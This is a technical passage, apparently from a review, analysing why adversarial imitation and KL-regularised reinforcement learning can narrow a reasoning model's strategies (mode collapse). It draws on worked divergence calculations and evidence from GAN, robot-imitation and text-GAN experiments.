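Like the two KL divergences, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the total variation distance are zero only when the policy matches the expert. For the GAN loss, Goodfellow and colleagues proved that an exact copy of the expert is the only minimum. They also proved that training reaches it if both models have unlimited capacity, the critic becomes optimal at every step and the policy's updates are small enough. The term "mode-seeking" therefore describes which imperfect policies score well.

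| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy (50%, 15%, 35%) | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Always pairs the ends | infinite | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Exact copy of the experts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model could represent only the first two policies, minimising the reverse KL would lead to the collapsed one, but minimising either of the other two measures would not. A model that can represent the exact copy does better on all three measures.

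In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) tested a learner that could not copy its expert exactly. The expert chose between two actions with equal probability and never took a third. The learner could always take the first action, always take the second, or mix all three. Reverse KL was lowest when the learner always took one of the expert's actions, while forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence were lowest for the mixture, which sometimes took the action the expert avoided. Ke and colleagues consider settling on one of the expert's actions the safer failure. If expert drivers pass a tree on the left or the right, a learner that always goes left is better than one that averages the two and hits the tree.

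A language model is much less restricted than a bell curve. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) compared a bell curve with a more flexible model by fitting each to a two-peaked target in simulation. The bell curve, which had two adjustable parameters, showed the familiar contrast between the two KL directions. The flexible model, which had a separate probability for each outcome, came close to the whole target under either direction. To mix three strategies, a language model only has to assign the right probabilities at the tokens where the solutions diverge.

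Capacity can still matter if the model cannot carry out a strategy properly. Suppose its proofs by induction usually contain an error that the experts' proofs never contain. The critic can then tell the model's inductions from the experts', so the model gets more reward by pairing the ends, even though the experts use both methods.

There is little experimental evidence on whether the direction of the KL matters in adversarial imitation. Ghasemipour and colleagues tested AIRL and FAIRL, which use opposite directions, on four simulated robots. They compared both with behavioural cloning, the robotics counterpart of SFT. With four demonstrations on the HalfCheetah robot, AIRL scored 8,043 and FAIRL 7,924, while cloning scored −62. However, each expert was a single trained policy, and the researchers note that testing the effect of mode-seeking would require experts with several modes of behaviour.

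A policy can also drop a strategy without penalty if the critic cannot distinguish it from another. For example, if the critic cannot distinguish pairing from induction, it treats them as one strategy that the experts use 95% of the time. A policy that pairs the ends 95% of the time, adds the numbers one by one 5% of the time and never uses induction is then indistinguishable from the experts to this critic. Ke and colleagues prove the general result that discarding information about the outputs can lower a divergence but never raise it.

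The number of demonstrations per question also matters. If each question comes with a single expert solution, a model that exactly reproduces the training data uses one strategy per question. The model may still learn from many questions that experts sometimes use pairing and sometimes induction, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. SFT on the same data has the same problem, so sparse demonstrations alone would not explain why an adversarially trained policy was narrower than an SFT model.

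Training the critic on old outputs can change the optimal policy. Ma and colleagues replace up to half of each critic batch with comparisons from earlier versions of the student, to make the critic more stable. The critic's best score then compares the teacher with a mixture of new and old outputs. Suppose half the policy outputs shown to the critic always came from the starting policy in the tables above. With the log-odds reward, the optimum would be about 80% pairing, 20% induction and no adding one by one, although 5% of experts add. Adding would disappear because the old outputs already contain too much of it. This calculation extends Ma and colleagues' theorem. Their own pool is less exposed to the problem because it keeps only recent comparisons, whereas RARO's buffer stores all past answers.

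Training may also end before it reaches any of these solutions.

### When the critic sees only the final answer

RARO's critic takes the question and the answer as input, but not the trace. Cai and colleagues give a formula for the best distribution of answers when the critic is fixed and a KL penalty with coefficient β keeps the policy close to the reference policy. The derivation below extends their setup to the traces.

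Let z be a trace, a the final answer and r(a) the critic's reward. The policy maximises

E_π[r(a)] − β KL(π ‖ ref)

over pairs of trace and answer. The solution multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

π*(z, a) = ref(z, a) × exp(r(a)/β) ÷ Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding up over all traces gives Cai and colleagues' formula for answers:

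π*(a) = ref(a) × exp(r(a)/β) ÷ Z

Dividing the first formula by the second cancels both the reward and Z:

π*(z | a) = ref(z | a)

Traces that reach the same answer keep the relative frequencies they had in the reference policy, because changing their mix incurs a KL penalty and adds no reward.

Suppose the reference policy tries three strategies on 60%, 30% and 10% of its attempts, and they succeed 50%, 50% and 20% of the time. Training then makes nearly every answer correct.

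| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Correct solutions, as a share of all attempts | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Share of correct solutions, before and after | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Strategy C makes up 4% of correct solutions both before and after training. Its share of all attempts falls from 10% to 4%, which looks like narrowing if a researcher counts every attempt. Because accuracy rises from 47% to 100%, four samples now contain 1.9 distinct correct strategies on average, up from 1.3.

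The same result holds for an answer key. In both cases, the KL penalty does little to preserve the mix of strategies. When β is 0.001, a policy that always used strategy A correctly would score only 0.00045 below the optimum, so chance variation during training could shift the mix a long way.

The result also depends on whether the answer shows the method used to reach it. A proof or a financial analysis does, unlike a bare number, so the critic can reward one method over another even if it is never given the trace.

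### When the critic rewards one strategy slightly more

Now suppose that the critic reads the traces and gives strategy B 0.01 more reward than A or C. Dividing the optimal probabilities of two outputs gives the formula at the centre of GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = ref(y₁)/ref(y₂) × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

At β = 0.001, the difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of B by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A larger KL coefficient makes the effect much smaller:

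| KL coefficient β | Odds of B multiplied by | B's share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No preference, any β | 1 | 32% |
| 0.04 | 1.3 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 56% |
| 0.001 | 22,000 | 99.99% |

A preference for the rare strategy C would work the same way. At β = 0.001, an extra reward of just 0.0027 would make C as common as A.

GRPO can enlarge such differences further. If the correct solutions in a group differ by only 0.01 in reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation produces advantages as large as if they had differed by 1. RARO leaves out this division.

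GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is often optimal under the objective, so better optimisation would not prevent it. They describe two ways it can happen. First, small differences in reward can become huge differences in probability, as in the example. Second, when rewards are equal, the trained policy keeps the reference policy's proportions, so a correct solution that was very rare stays very rare relative to the others. Weakening the penalty does not help in the second case, because its coefficient β cancels out. Switching from a reverse to a forward KL penalty changes the optimal distribution but does not ensure diversity either.

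With no penalty, the best policy under a fixed reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe this as turning the language model into a degenerate distribution. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards this collapse to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes.

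GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the equal-reward case on a language model with 3 billion parameters. They asked it for a random integer, 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number. Most collapsed to 1, which the starting model already produced more often. The others must have collapsed to 2, although the formula predicts that 1 should remain more common when rewards are equal. At least in those runs, something in the training process must have added to the narrowing.

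Mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA) raises the reward of good outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. The increase is β × [log ref(z) − log ref(y)], where y is the rare output and z is a common good one. This exactly offsets the reference policy's bias. Many runs with MARA produced the answers 1 and 2 about equally often while still using the correct format.

### Why full support does not prevent collapse

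*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Its generator introduces errors into correct reasoning steps instead of imitating experts, and a process reward model, which judges individual steps, learns to detect the errors. A KL penalty and an entropy bonus keep both models' outputs varied.

They argue that because an exponential is always positive, the optimal policy gives every output a positive probability (has full support) if the reference policy does. Their corollary, "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", states that the generator cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution.

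The proof shows that each probability is above zero, but not how far above. In the example with β = 0.001, all three strategies keep positive probability, but a user would need about 11,000 correct solutions, on average, to see strategy A once and about 165,000 to see C. A language model's output layer also gives every token a positive probability, so even a badly collapsed model normally has full support until a sampling rule discards unlikely tokens.

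A lower bound makes the comparison more precise. If rewards range from r_min to r_max, the formula implies

π*(y) ≥ ref(y) × exp(−[r_max − r_min]/β)

The generator's rewards range from −1 to 1. With a coefficient of 1, and ignoring the entropy bonus, every output would keep at least e⁻², or about 14%, of its reference probability. With a coefficient of 0.001, the bound is e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, which is too small to be a useful guarantee. Juneja and colleagues do not use this bound in their argument, but they note that the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs as the coefficient approaches zero.

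They also tested training without the entropy bonus. The accuracy of a model using the resulting process reward model fell from 85.2% to 80.9%. This suggests the bonus helped, but they did not measure how varied the generator's errors were.

### When the critic keeps learning

The factor of 22,000 assumes that the critic's preference stays fixed while the policy adapts to it completely. In adversarial imitation the critic also learns, and this can change the result dramatically. If the critic stays optimal and the reward is its log-odds, the policy minimises

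KL(π ‖ p) + β KL(π ‖ ref)

Solving this gives a weighted blend of the experts and the reference policy:

π*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1/(1+β)) × ref(y)^(β/(1+β))

With β = 0.001 and the experts and starting policy from the odd-numbers example, each strategy's share would be within about 0.01 percentage points of its share among the experts. If the critic also had a permanent bias of 0.01 toward induction, the odds of induction would rise by only 1%. This derivation combines the optimal critic with the usual KL penalty.

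The difference arises because an optimal critic lowers its reward for a strategy as the policy uses it more. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a similar correction for ordinary reinforcement learning, dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. A critic that scores one solution at a time cannot see how often the policy uses each strategy and has to learn this from repeated examples. A small bias toward one strategy is harmless if the critic's scores respond to frequency, but it can remove almost every other strategy if they do not.

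The timing of the updates matters for the same reason. In the example, the optimal critic scores pairing 0.12 above induction after its first update, because the policy uses both less than the experts do and pairing is further below the experts' share. If the critic then stayed frozen while the policy trained to its optimum with β = 0.001, the policy would use pairing almost exclusively.

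## Why training may narrow the policy before it reaches the optimum

The guarantee of an exact copy assumes that the critic becomes optimal before every policy update and that each policy update is small. Real training alternates between updating two imperfect models and estimates each update from a limited batch of samples. GAN researchers have traced mode collapse to several effects of these approximations, and have proposed changes to training based on most of their explanations. A critic that keeps learning pushes the policy back toward neglected strategies, but the push weakens as those strategies become rare.

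### Responding to the current critic

Metz and colleagues describe every generator update as a partial collapse toward the critic's highest-rated output, because producing only that output is the best strategy against a fixed critic. The critic's next update lowers that output's rating, which can start the mode cycling seen in their eight-cluster test.

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans et al., 2016) describes a simple game with the same behaviour. One player adjusts x to make the product xy smaller, while the other adjusts y to make it larger. The game has an equilibrium at x = y = 0, but players who follow their gradients circle it without reaching it. For the odd-numbers question, x could stand for how much the policy overuses pairing, and y for how much the critic penalizes pairing. While the policy overuses pairing, y rises and pushes x down. When x reaches zero, y is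 still positive, so x keeps falling and the policy starts to underuse pairing. A critic that adjusted instantly would have stopped penalizing pairing by then, and the policy would settle.

Metz and colleagues' remedy, unrolled training, lets the generator take the critic's reaction into account. Before each generator update, the program simulates K further updates of the critic. The generator then optimises

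f_K(G, D) = f(G, D_K(G, D))

Here f is the GAN's value and D_K is the critic after the simulated updates. The first part of the gradient is the effect of the generator's change on its score under D_K, and the second is the effect of that change on D_K itself. Ordinary training leaves out the second part, even if the critic gets K extra updates each round. Including it discourages concentration because the generator's gradient then accounts for the lower score that concentrating would lead to. With ten simulated updates, the generator in the eight-cluster test stopped cycling and spread its output over all eight clusters.

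Unrolling would be hard to apply to a language model. It requires computing how a change in the policy alters the critic's next updates, but the two models are linked only by sampled text, which gradients cannot pass through. Keeping policy updates small and updating the critic often approximates unrolling with less compute.

In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) wrote GAIL's training as a pair of differential equations and found another source of instability. If the weight λ on the entropy term is above zero, a policy that exactly matches the expert will drift away again, because the term still rewards randomness when the critic no longer provides a corrective signal. Setting λ to zero makes the exact match an equilibrium. The drift makes the policy more random than the expert, so it can explain oscillation but not narrowing. Luo and colleagues added a term that pulls the critic's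 output toward 0.5, which reduced the oscillation on simulated robots.

### Judging one solution at a time

A critic that scores each output separately gives the generator no signal to make its outputs differ from one another. Salimans and colleagues describe all the outputs converging on the single point that the critic currently scores as most realistic. Once they reach it, the critic learns to reject that point, but its gradient cannot separate identical outputs because it pushes them all in the same direction.

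This last step does not apply to language models. A policy draws its solutions at random, and two draws can use different strategies and earn different rewards. A rare strategy can therefore recover as long as the policy still samples it.

*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) gives the critic a pack of m outputs from the same source, and the critic judges them all with one verdict. If four solutions in a pack all pair the ends, that is evidence of narrowness, which the critic couldn't get from any one solution alone.

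Lin and colleagues' analysis uses the total variation distance, which determines how often the best possible critic gives a correct verdict. Suppose experts use ten strategies equally often. One policy never uses two of them and uses each of the others 12.5% of the time. Another policy uses all ten, five of them 14% of the time each and the other five 6% each. In this example, adapted from theirs, both policies are at a distance of 0.2 from the experts when the critic judges single outputs, but the two distances grow at different rates as the critic judges larger packs of outputs together.

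| Solutions per verdict | Two strategies missing | All ten used, unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.34 |

A critic that judges single solutions penalises the two policies equally, while a critic that judges packs of four penalises the policy with missing strategies much more. Lin and colleagues prove that if the distance for single solutions is d, the distance for packs of m is at most 1 − (1 − d)ᵐ. The policy with missing strategies reaches this maximum.

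In a toy test with 25 clusters, an ordinary GAN covered 17.3 on average, and the same GAN with packs of two covered 23.8. The packed critic has slightly more parameters, but changing the parameter count without packing made little difference.

For reasoning, the critic would need packs of expert solutions to the same question, but many datasets have only one solution per question. If the packs mixed solutions to different questions, the critic could detect only habits that recur across questions, such as using induction wherever possible.

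### Forgetting earlier outputs

A critic that trains only on the generator's latest outputs faces a new task after every generator update, and learning the new task can erase what it learned from earlier ones. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) uses this to explain why a generator can return to a mode that the critic had learned to reject. Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, showed that critics forget even when the real data stay the same. How much they forget depends on how different the successive generators are.

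The usual remedy is replay. *Learning from Simulated and Unsupervised Images through Adversarial Training* (2016) draws half of the generated pictures in each critic batch from a store of earlier ones, because the critic should still recognise anything the generator has ever produced as generated. RARO applies the same idea to text with its buffer, as do Ma and colleagues by keeping recent comparisons.

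Besides shifting the optimal policy, replay can weaken the correction of a narrow one. Suppose experts use pairing and induction equally often, but the policy now uses pairing 99% of the time. An optimal critic trained on the policy's current solutions would score induction above pairing by log 99, or about 4.6. If half of the policy solutions in its batches were replayed from a period when the policy used both equally, the difference would be only about 1.1. If that half came instead from a period when the policy used induction 99% of the time, the mixture would be balanced and the critic would score the two strategies equally. Replay thus encourages the policy's average over time to match the experts, but the final policy may still be narrow.

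### Limits on the critic's size

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a small critic can fail to detect that a generator has limited variety. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a critic with N parameters can give a generator with only about N/ε² different outputs an average score within ε of the full data distribution's.

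The proof uses a generator that repeats only that many outputs, drawn at random from the real data. There are few enough distinct critics of this size that every one of them gives the sample nearly the same average score as the full distribution. Showing the critic more real data doesn't help, because its size limits what it can distinguish.

The evidence from small experiments is mixed. Arora and Zhang found that the diversity of generated faces grew roughly in proportion to the critic's size before levelling off, but Lin and colleagues found that the critic's size made little difference in their experiment with 25 clusters.

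The theorem gives little reason to expect a loss of reasoning strategies. For a critic with a billion parameters and ε = 0.1, the number of outputs in the theorem is about 100 billion. The generator in the proof also repeats a random sample of the experts' outputs, so it would keep every common strategy in nearly the right proportion and lose mostly variety of wording. A critic that cannot tell two strategies apart is still the greater danger, and the remedy is a critic that represents methods better.

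Arora and colleagues proposed training a mixture of generators and critics, usually no more than five of each, because a mixture can match a more complicated distribution than one generator can. Some members still tended to collapse and lose their weight in the mixture, so the team added a penalty for uneven weights.

### How strongly the critic pulls a strategy back

To see how well an optimal critic's log-odds reward protects variety, suppose again that experts use pairing and induction equally often. Let q be the share of the policy's solutions that use pairing, with q above one half. Induction then earns log[q/(1 − q)] more reward than pairing. If the policy's choice depends on one adjustable number, the log-odds of pairing, the gradient that pushes this number back toward balance has size

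restoring force = q(1 − q) × reward gap

The factor q(1 − q) appears because the policy learns only from its own samples, which allow a comparison of the two strategies only if they include both. SFT trains the policy on the experts' samples, so its force is the difference between the experts' share of induction and the policy's.

| Pairing / induction | Reward gap | Critic's restoring force | SFT's restoring force | Groups of 16 without induction |
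|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.03% |
| 80% / 20% | 1.39 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 3% |
| 90% / 10% | 2.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 19% |
| 99% / 1% | 4.60 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 85% |
| 99.9% / 0.1% | 6.91 | 0.007 | 0.50 | 98% |

The two forces are in units that are not strictly comparable, but their trends can be compared. As the policy narrows, SFT corrects it more strongly. The critic's preference for induction also keeps growing, but its effect on the policy peaks at a split of about 82% to 18% and then fades. A temporary disturbance, such as a few hundred steps with a biased critic, could therefore leave the policy so narrow that it recovers only slowly.

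With GRPO, the correction also arrives irregularly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance that all G answers in a group are right or all are wrong, in which case the group produces no update. Applied to two strategies, the formula is

P(no contrast) = q^G + (1 − q)^G

When the policy uses pairing 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 samples contain only pairing, so they provide no information about induction. When one induction sample appears in a group, dividing by the group's standard deviation gives it an advantage of 3.9. Larger groups help, but 53% of groups of 64 would still contain no induction.

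### Drift between equally rewarded strategies

A critic may also have no preference between two strategies. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, analyse what happens to correct solutions that all earn the same reward. Their Diversity Decay Theorem covers three training methods: GRPO; STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For two correct traces with probabilities p_a and p_b, it describes how log(p_a/p_b) changes during training:

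- **STaR:** the rate of change is (p_a − p_b)/ρ, where ρ is the total probability of a correct trace. The more common trace gains on the other, which widens the difference and speeds up the gain, until one trace takes over.
- **GRPO:** the rate is zero. The traces keep their proportions on average, but nothing restores the proportions after a chance change.
- **DPO:** the rate has the opposite sign to log(p_a/p_b), so the probabilities move toward equality. This applies to traces, which may be mere rewordings of one another.

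Under GRPO, every batch contains slightly too many solutions of one kind by chance. The update preserves part of that excess, so the policy drifts randomly until one or a few traces dominate. The noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated a policy with 12 traces, eight of them correct and grouped into three strategies. With batches of 16, a single trace typically came to dominate after about 4,700 steps, while with batches of 64, none had done so by step 5,000.

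The zero rate for GRPO depends on how the update changes probabilities. The theorem assumes that each update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded traces by the same factor. If each trace instead has its own adjustable score (a logit) and training follows the ordinary gradient of average reward, the rate is (1 − ρ)(p_a − p_b). The more common trace's probability then grows relative to the other's for as long as the policy makes mistakes, much as in STaR. This could help explain why most of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with equal rewards ended on the number the starting model preferred.

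Small groups add to the problem. *F-GRPO* (2026) points out that an update can move probability away from correct solutions missing from the group. Consider a policy that solves a question by pairing 79% of the time, solves it by induction 1% of the time, and is wrong the other 20%. About 83% of groups of 16 contain both right and wrong answers but no induction. Each of those groups raises the odds of pairing relative to induction. Under the theorem's assumptions, the rare groups that include an induction make up for this on average, but a short run may contain too few of them.

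These results also apply to critics that often declare a tie, as RARO's can. If the critic calls every answer in a group a tie, GRPO makes no update from the rewards, so the mix of strategies neither drifts nor recovers. Suppose each answer has a 95% chance of a tie, independently of the others. Then 44% of groups of 16 are all ties, and in most of the rest the whole update depends on the one or two answers that didn't tie. If one answer that uses induction loses because of clumsy wording, the policy becomes less likely to use induction. A critic that mostly declares ties therefore removes most of the restoring force but leaves some of the noise.

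### What changes with a pretrained language model

A GAN generator usually starts from random weights and has to learn every mode. A pretrained policy can already use several strategies on many problems, so the restoring force is still substantial when training starts. The critic is usually pretrained too and may recognise induction before adversarial training begins, which should make it less likely to forget the strategy completely.

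The Diversity Decay Theorem applies to a single fixed question with a finite set of traces and a separate logit for each trace. It does not cover a reward that changes as the critic learns. A language model has so many possible traces that any long one has a negligible probability, so p_a − p_b is close to zero for almost every pair. The feedback can still operate at the few tokens where strategies diverge, such as the first words of a proof by induction, because many traces share each choice made there.

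The model also uses the same parameters for every question, so training on one type of problem can affect how it solves others. Training on problems that require induction could preserve the use of induction on problems where it is optional. The policy could equally learn to avoid induction on one type of problem and then stop using it on others.

Shared parameters also make chance a less likely cause of collapse. Suppose each update moves the policy a tenth of the way toward the mix of strategies in its batch. With 16 solutions per batch, sampling noise would halve the probability that two random solutions use different strategies in about 1,100 updates. If the policy had a single preference between strategies, shared across questions, and each batch contained 16 solutions to each of 64 questions, halving would take about 71,000 updates. Ma and colleagues' adversarial training lasted 748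 updates. In a run of that length, a consistent bias toward common strategies in the critic or the feedback could narrow the policy much faster than sampling noise.

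## What earlier adversarial networks did with images, robots and text

Researchers had worked with adversarial networks for about a decade before applying them to reasoning models. In those earlier experiments, the networks sometimes lost nearly all the modes in the data and sometimes covered every one. The outcome depended on the size of the networks, the information the critic received and the kind of policy.

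### Counting modes in generated images

Much of the evidence on images comes from the Stacked MNIST data set. Metz and colleagues made each picture in their version from three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel. Ten digits in three channels give 1,000 combinations, each of which is a mode. They drew 25,600 pictures from each trained generator, had a classifier read the digits, and counted the combinations that appeared.

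*VEEGAN* (2017) introduced a GAN with an extra network that maps pictures back to the generator's noise. This GAN captured the most modes in a comparison where every method used the same generator design, while the unrolled GAN averaged only 48.7 modes. Lin and colleagues then repeated the comparison with their packed critic, which judges several pictures at once.

| Generator | Modes found, out of 1,000 | Reported by |
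|---|---|---|
| Unrolled GAN, in the shared comparison | 48.7 | *VEEGAN* |
| Unrolled GAN with ten simulated critic updates | up to 820 | Lin and colleagues |
| GAN with a packed critic | 1,000 in every trial | Lin and colleagues |
| Ordinary GAN of reasonable size | 1,000 | Metz and colleagues |

The count of 48.7 understates the collapse. The same generator had a reverse KL divergence of 4.32 from an even spread over all the modes, the same as a generator that used just 13 modes equally often.

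An ordinary GAN of reasonable size needed no remedy for mode collapse. Researchers often test remedies on networks chosen because they collapse. *Distribution Fitting for Combating Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2022) used a design from Lin and colleagues instead of the original because it showed the problem better. In one experiment, it also cut the critic's layers to a half or a quarter of their width. Its generator for tests on clusters of points had only about 50,000 parameters. Such tests are useful for comparing remedies, but they provide little evidence about how often a large network would collapse.

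Arora and Zhang used the birthday test to estimate that a standard generator trained on photographs of celebrities could produce 160,000 different faces. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, a mixture of several generators, meant to increase diversity, produced duplicates at the same batch size as the standard generator, about 400.

*High Diversity Attribute Guided Face Generation with GANs* (2018) found duplicates in more than half of its batches of 250 generated faces. That suggests the generator could produce about 60,000 different faces, three times the number in the training set, so it was not just copying its data. This estimate is not directly comparable with Arora and Zhang's, because they looked for duplicates by eye and the 2018 test used a face-recognition network.

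Both estimates count individual faces, not kinds of face. A generator could make 60,000 different faces that all smile at the camera, just as a language model could phrase one strategy in many ways.

### Imitating experts with several behaviours

Experiments with simulated robots are closer to the question about strategies, because their modes are ways of acting and researchers know how many there are. Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained GAIL on unlabelled demonstrations from experts who did different things. They gave the policy an extra input, a random latent code i, and trained another network to guess the code from the robot's behaviour. The policy's reward became

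reward = critic's reward + λ log p(i | s, a)

Here p(i | s, a) is the probability that the guessing network assigns to the correct code. With two equally likely codes, the average logarithm of this probability is at most log 0.5, or −0.69, if the policy ignores the code, and close to zero if the policy behaves in clearly different ways under the two codes.

| Demonstrations | Learned without the extra reward | Learned with the extra reward |
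|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching two targets | One target | Both targets |
| Arm reaching four targets | Two targets | Four with a discrete code, two with a continuous one |
| Walker running forwards, running backwards and jumping | Jumping | All three |
| Humanoid running forwards, running backwards and balancing | Balancing | All three, but running backwards less well |

The policies trained without the extra reward also received the code, so they could have represented several behaviours but did not learn them. This is strong evidence that adversarial imitation can drop behaviours that the experts demonstrated. It does not show that the critic caused this, because Hausman and colleagues did not compare these policies with ones trained by supervised learning. Most of the behaviours also had different goals, whereas reasoning strategies are different ways to reach the same goal.

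One of their tests did use a single goal. The expert always reached the target in the same way, but the policy learned two paths to it, one for each code. The extra reward can therefore create variety that was not in the demonstrations. In a reasoning model, that variety might be superficial. The policy could make the code easy to guess by opening its solutions with a different phrase for each code while always using the same strategy, pairing the ends.

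Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, used nearly the same idea for simulated driving. In their 80 human demonstrations, a car passed another on the left or right. Ordinary GAIL learned to pass on the right and then swerve suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attributed this to the critic, which scored one situation and action at a time. Most moments of the manoeuvre resembled something a human driver did, although no human drove the whole path that way. With a latent code, the policy learned to pass cleanly on either side, and the guessing network, trained without labels, classified 82% of the human drivers' actions correctly.

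A critic that scores short passages of a reasoning trace could make the same mistake. It might reward a solution that starts as a proof by induction and ends by pairing numbers, because each passage looks like an expert's. A critic that scores the whole trace is more likely to detect that the parts don't fit together.

Each value of the latent code also needs a probability. Li, Song and Ermon set these in advance and made the two codes equally likely. If 95% of experts used one strategy, an even split would encourage the policy to use the rare one much more often than the experts do. That might help exploration, but the policy would no longer imitate the experts faithfully.

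#### Wasserstein losses and longer windows

InfoGAIL also used a Wasserstein loss, partly to prevent mode collapse. A critic with this loss learns to give expert behaviour a higher average score than the policy's, under limits on how steeply the score can change, rather than to estimate a probability. Replacing the loss with the original GAN loss reduced the average distance driven from 1,227 to 1,178, but that experiment used no latent code and did not measure how varied the driving was.

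Li, Vlastelica and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations*, compared the Wasserstein loss with a least-squares loss on a four-legged robot. A person demonstrated a backflip by carrying the robot through the motion. The least-squares critic is trained to output +1 for the demonstration and −1 for the policy. The usual formula turns any output of −1 or below into a reward of zero, so a nearly correct attempt can earn no more than a hopeless one. The Wasserstein critic gave a more gradual reward.

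With the Wasserstein loss, the backflips had an average distance of 477 from the demonstrations, compared with 814 for the least-squares loss and 878 for a robot that stood still. However, the Wasserstein critic received 16 consecutive observations and the least-squares critic only two. When the demonstrations came from a simulated expert, the Wasserstein critic received two observations and the least-squares critic eight, but the Wasserstein policy still got a higher task reward, 0.36 compared with 0.12. The loss therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of observations.

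A separate test on standing up compared windows of two, four and eight observations. Longer windows helped the policy learn somewhat faster and better from simulated demonstrations. They had no clear benefit with hand-held demonstrations, and sometimes prevented the robot from learning the motion at all.

This work uses "mode collapse" differently, to mean that a policy copies only an easy part of one motion. A reasoning model would do the same if it copied an expert's setup of a problem but never finished the proof. That would be a serious failure, but it would not reduce the number of strategies among correct solutions.

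#### What happens as the number of behaviours grows

*DPAIL* (Choi, Jeong et al., NeurIPS 2025) compared several methods on tasks with up to eight behaviours. Its GAIL policy was Gaussian, meaning it had one preferred action in each situation plus random variation. Such a policy has difficulty representing a choice between running forwards and running backwards. The DPAIL method instead uses a diffusion policy, which refines random noise into a plan and can represent several distinct plans. A third method trained the same diffusion network by supervised learning.

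The table gives each method's score and its effective number of behaviours, calculated from the average entropies that Choi and colleagues report. A score of 1 means that the method matched the expert on the robot tasks, or reached a goal on every attempt in the mazes.

| Task | Behaviours shown | GAIL | Supervised diffusion | DPAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah running | 2 | 0.96, with 1.0 behaviours | 1.01, with 1.8 | 1.02, with 1.8 |
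| Medium maze | 3 | 0.76, with 1.1 | 0.93, with 2.5 | 0.99, with 2.5 |
| Large maze | 5 | 0.94, with 1.1 | 0.94, with 2.6 | 1.00, with 2.8 |
| Ant walking to targets | 8 | 0.57, with 4.5 | 0.22, with 4.6 | 0.67, with 5.6 |

GAIL almost perfectly matched the expert's score on HalfCheetah, even though its robot always ran in the same direction. The score counts only the behaviour the robot performed best, so it did not reflect the loss of the other direction.

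In another task, an ant-like robot learned to run in one to four directions. With ten demonstrations, GAIL's score fell from 0.50 for one direction to 0.01 for four, while DPAIL's fell from 0.67 to 0.56. GAIL's entropy was high with four directions only because the robot moved almost at random.

The most useful comparison is between DPAIL and supervised diffusion, because both used the same network. Averaged over all six tasks, DPAIL scored higher and had almost the same entropy (0.90, compared with 0.93 for supervised learning). Adversarial training therefore does not necessarily narrow a policy that can represent many behaviours. In this respect, a language model is more like the diffusion policy than the Gaussian one.

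There is an important difference in how the policies learn, though. DPAIL builds its critic from the policy itself:

D = p_new ÷ (p_new + p_old)

The training that teaches this critic to recognise expert demonstrations also directly raises the new policy's probability of producing them. Every demonstration that contains a behaviour makes that behaviour more likely, even if the policy has stopped using it. A reasoning model trained with GRPO learns only from its own samples, so demonstrations don't directly raise the probability of behaviours it has stopped using. DPAIL's result is therefore weaker evidence about reasoning models than one would expect from the matching networks.

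### Text generators and the temperature sweep

Text GANs are the closest predecessors of today's adversarially trained language models. SeqGAN (Yu and colleagues, 2017) used the critic's score as a reward, as GAIL does. It judged an unfinished sentence by completing it several times and having the critic score the results. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) describes the systems that soon followed, including RankGAN, MaliGAN, TextGAN and LeakGAN. Nearly all the papers on these systems measured the quality of the generated sentences but not their diversity.

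One popular test used artificial data from a small random network, called the oracle. It scored each generator by how unlikely the oracle was to produce the same output, so lower scores were better. SeqGAN scored 8.74, LeakGAN 7.04 and the best GAN 6.91. A model trained by maximum likelihood, the method behind SFT, scored 9.40, so adversarial training seemed to have worked.

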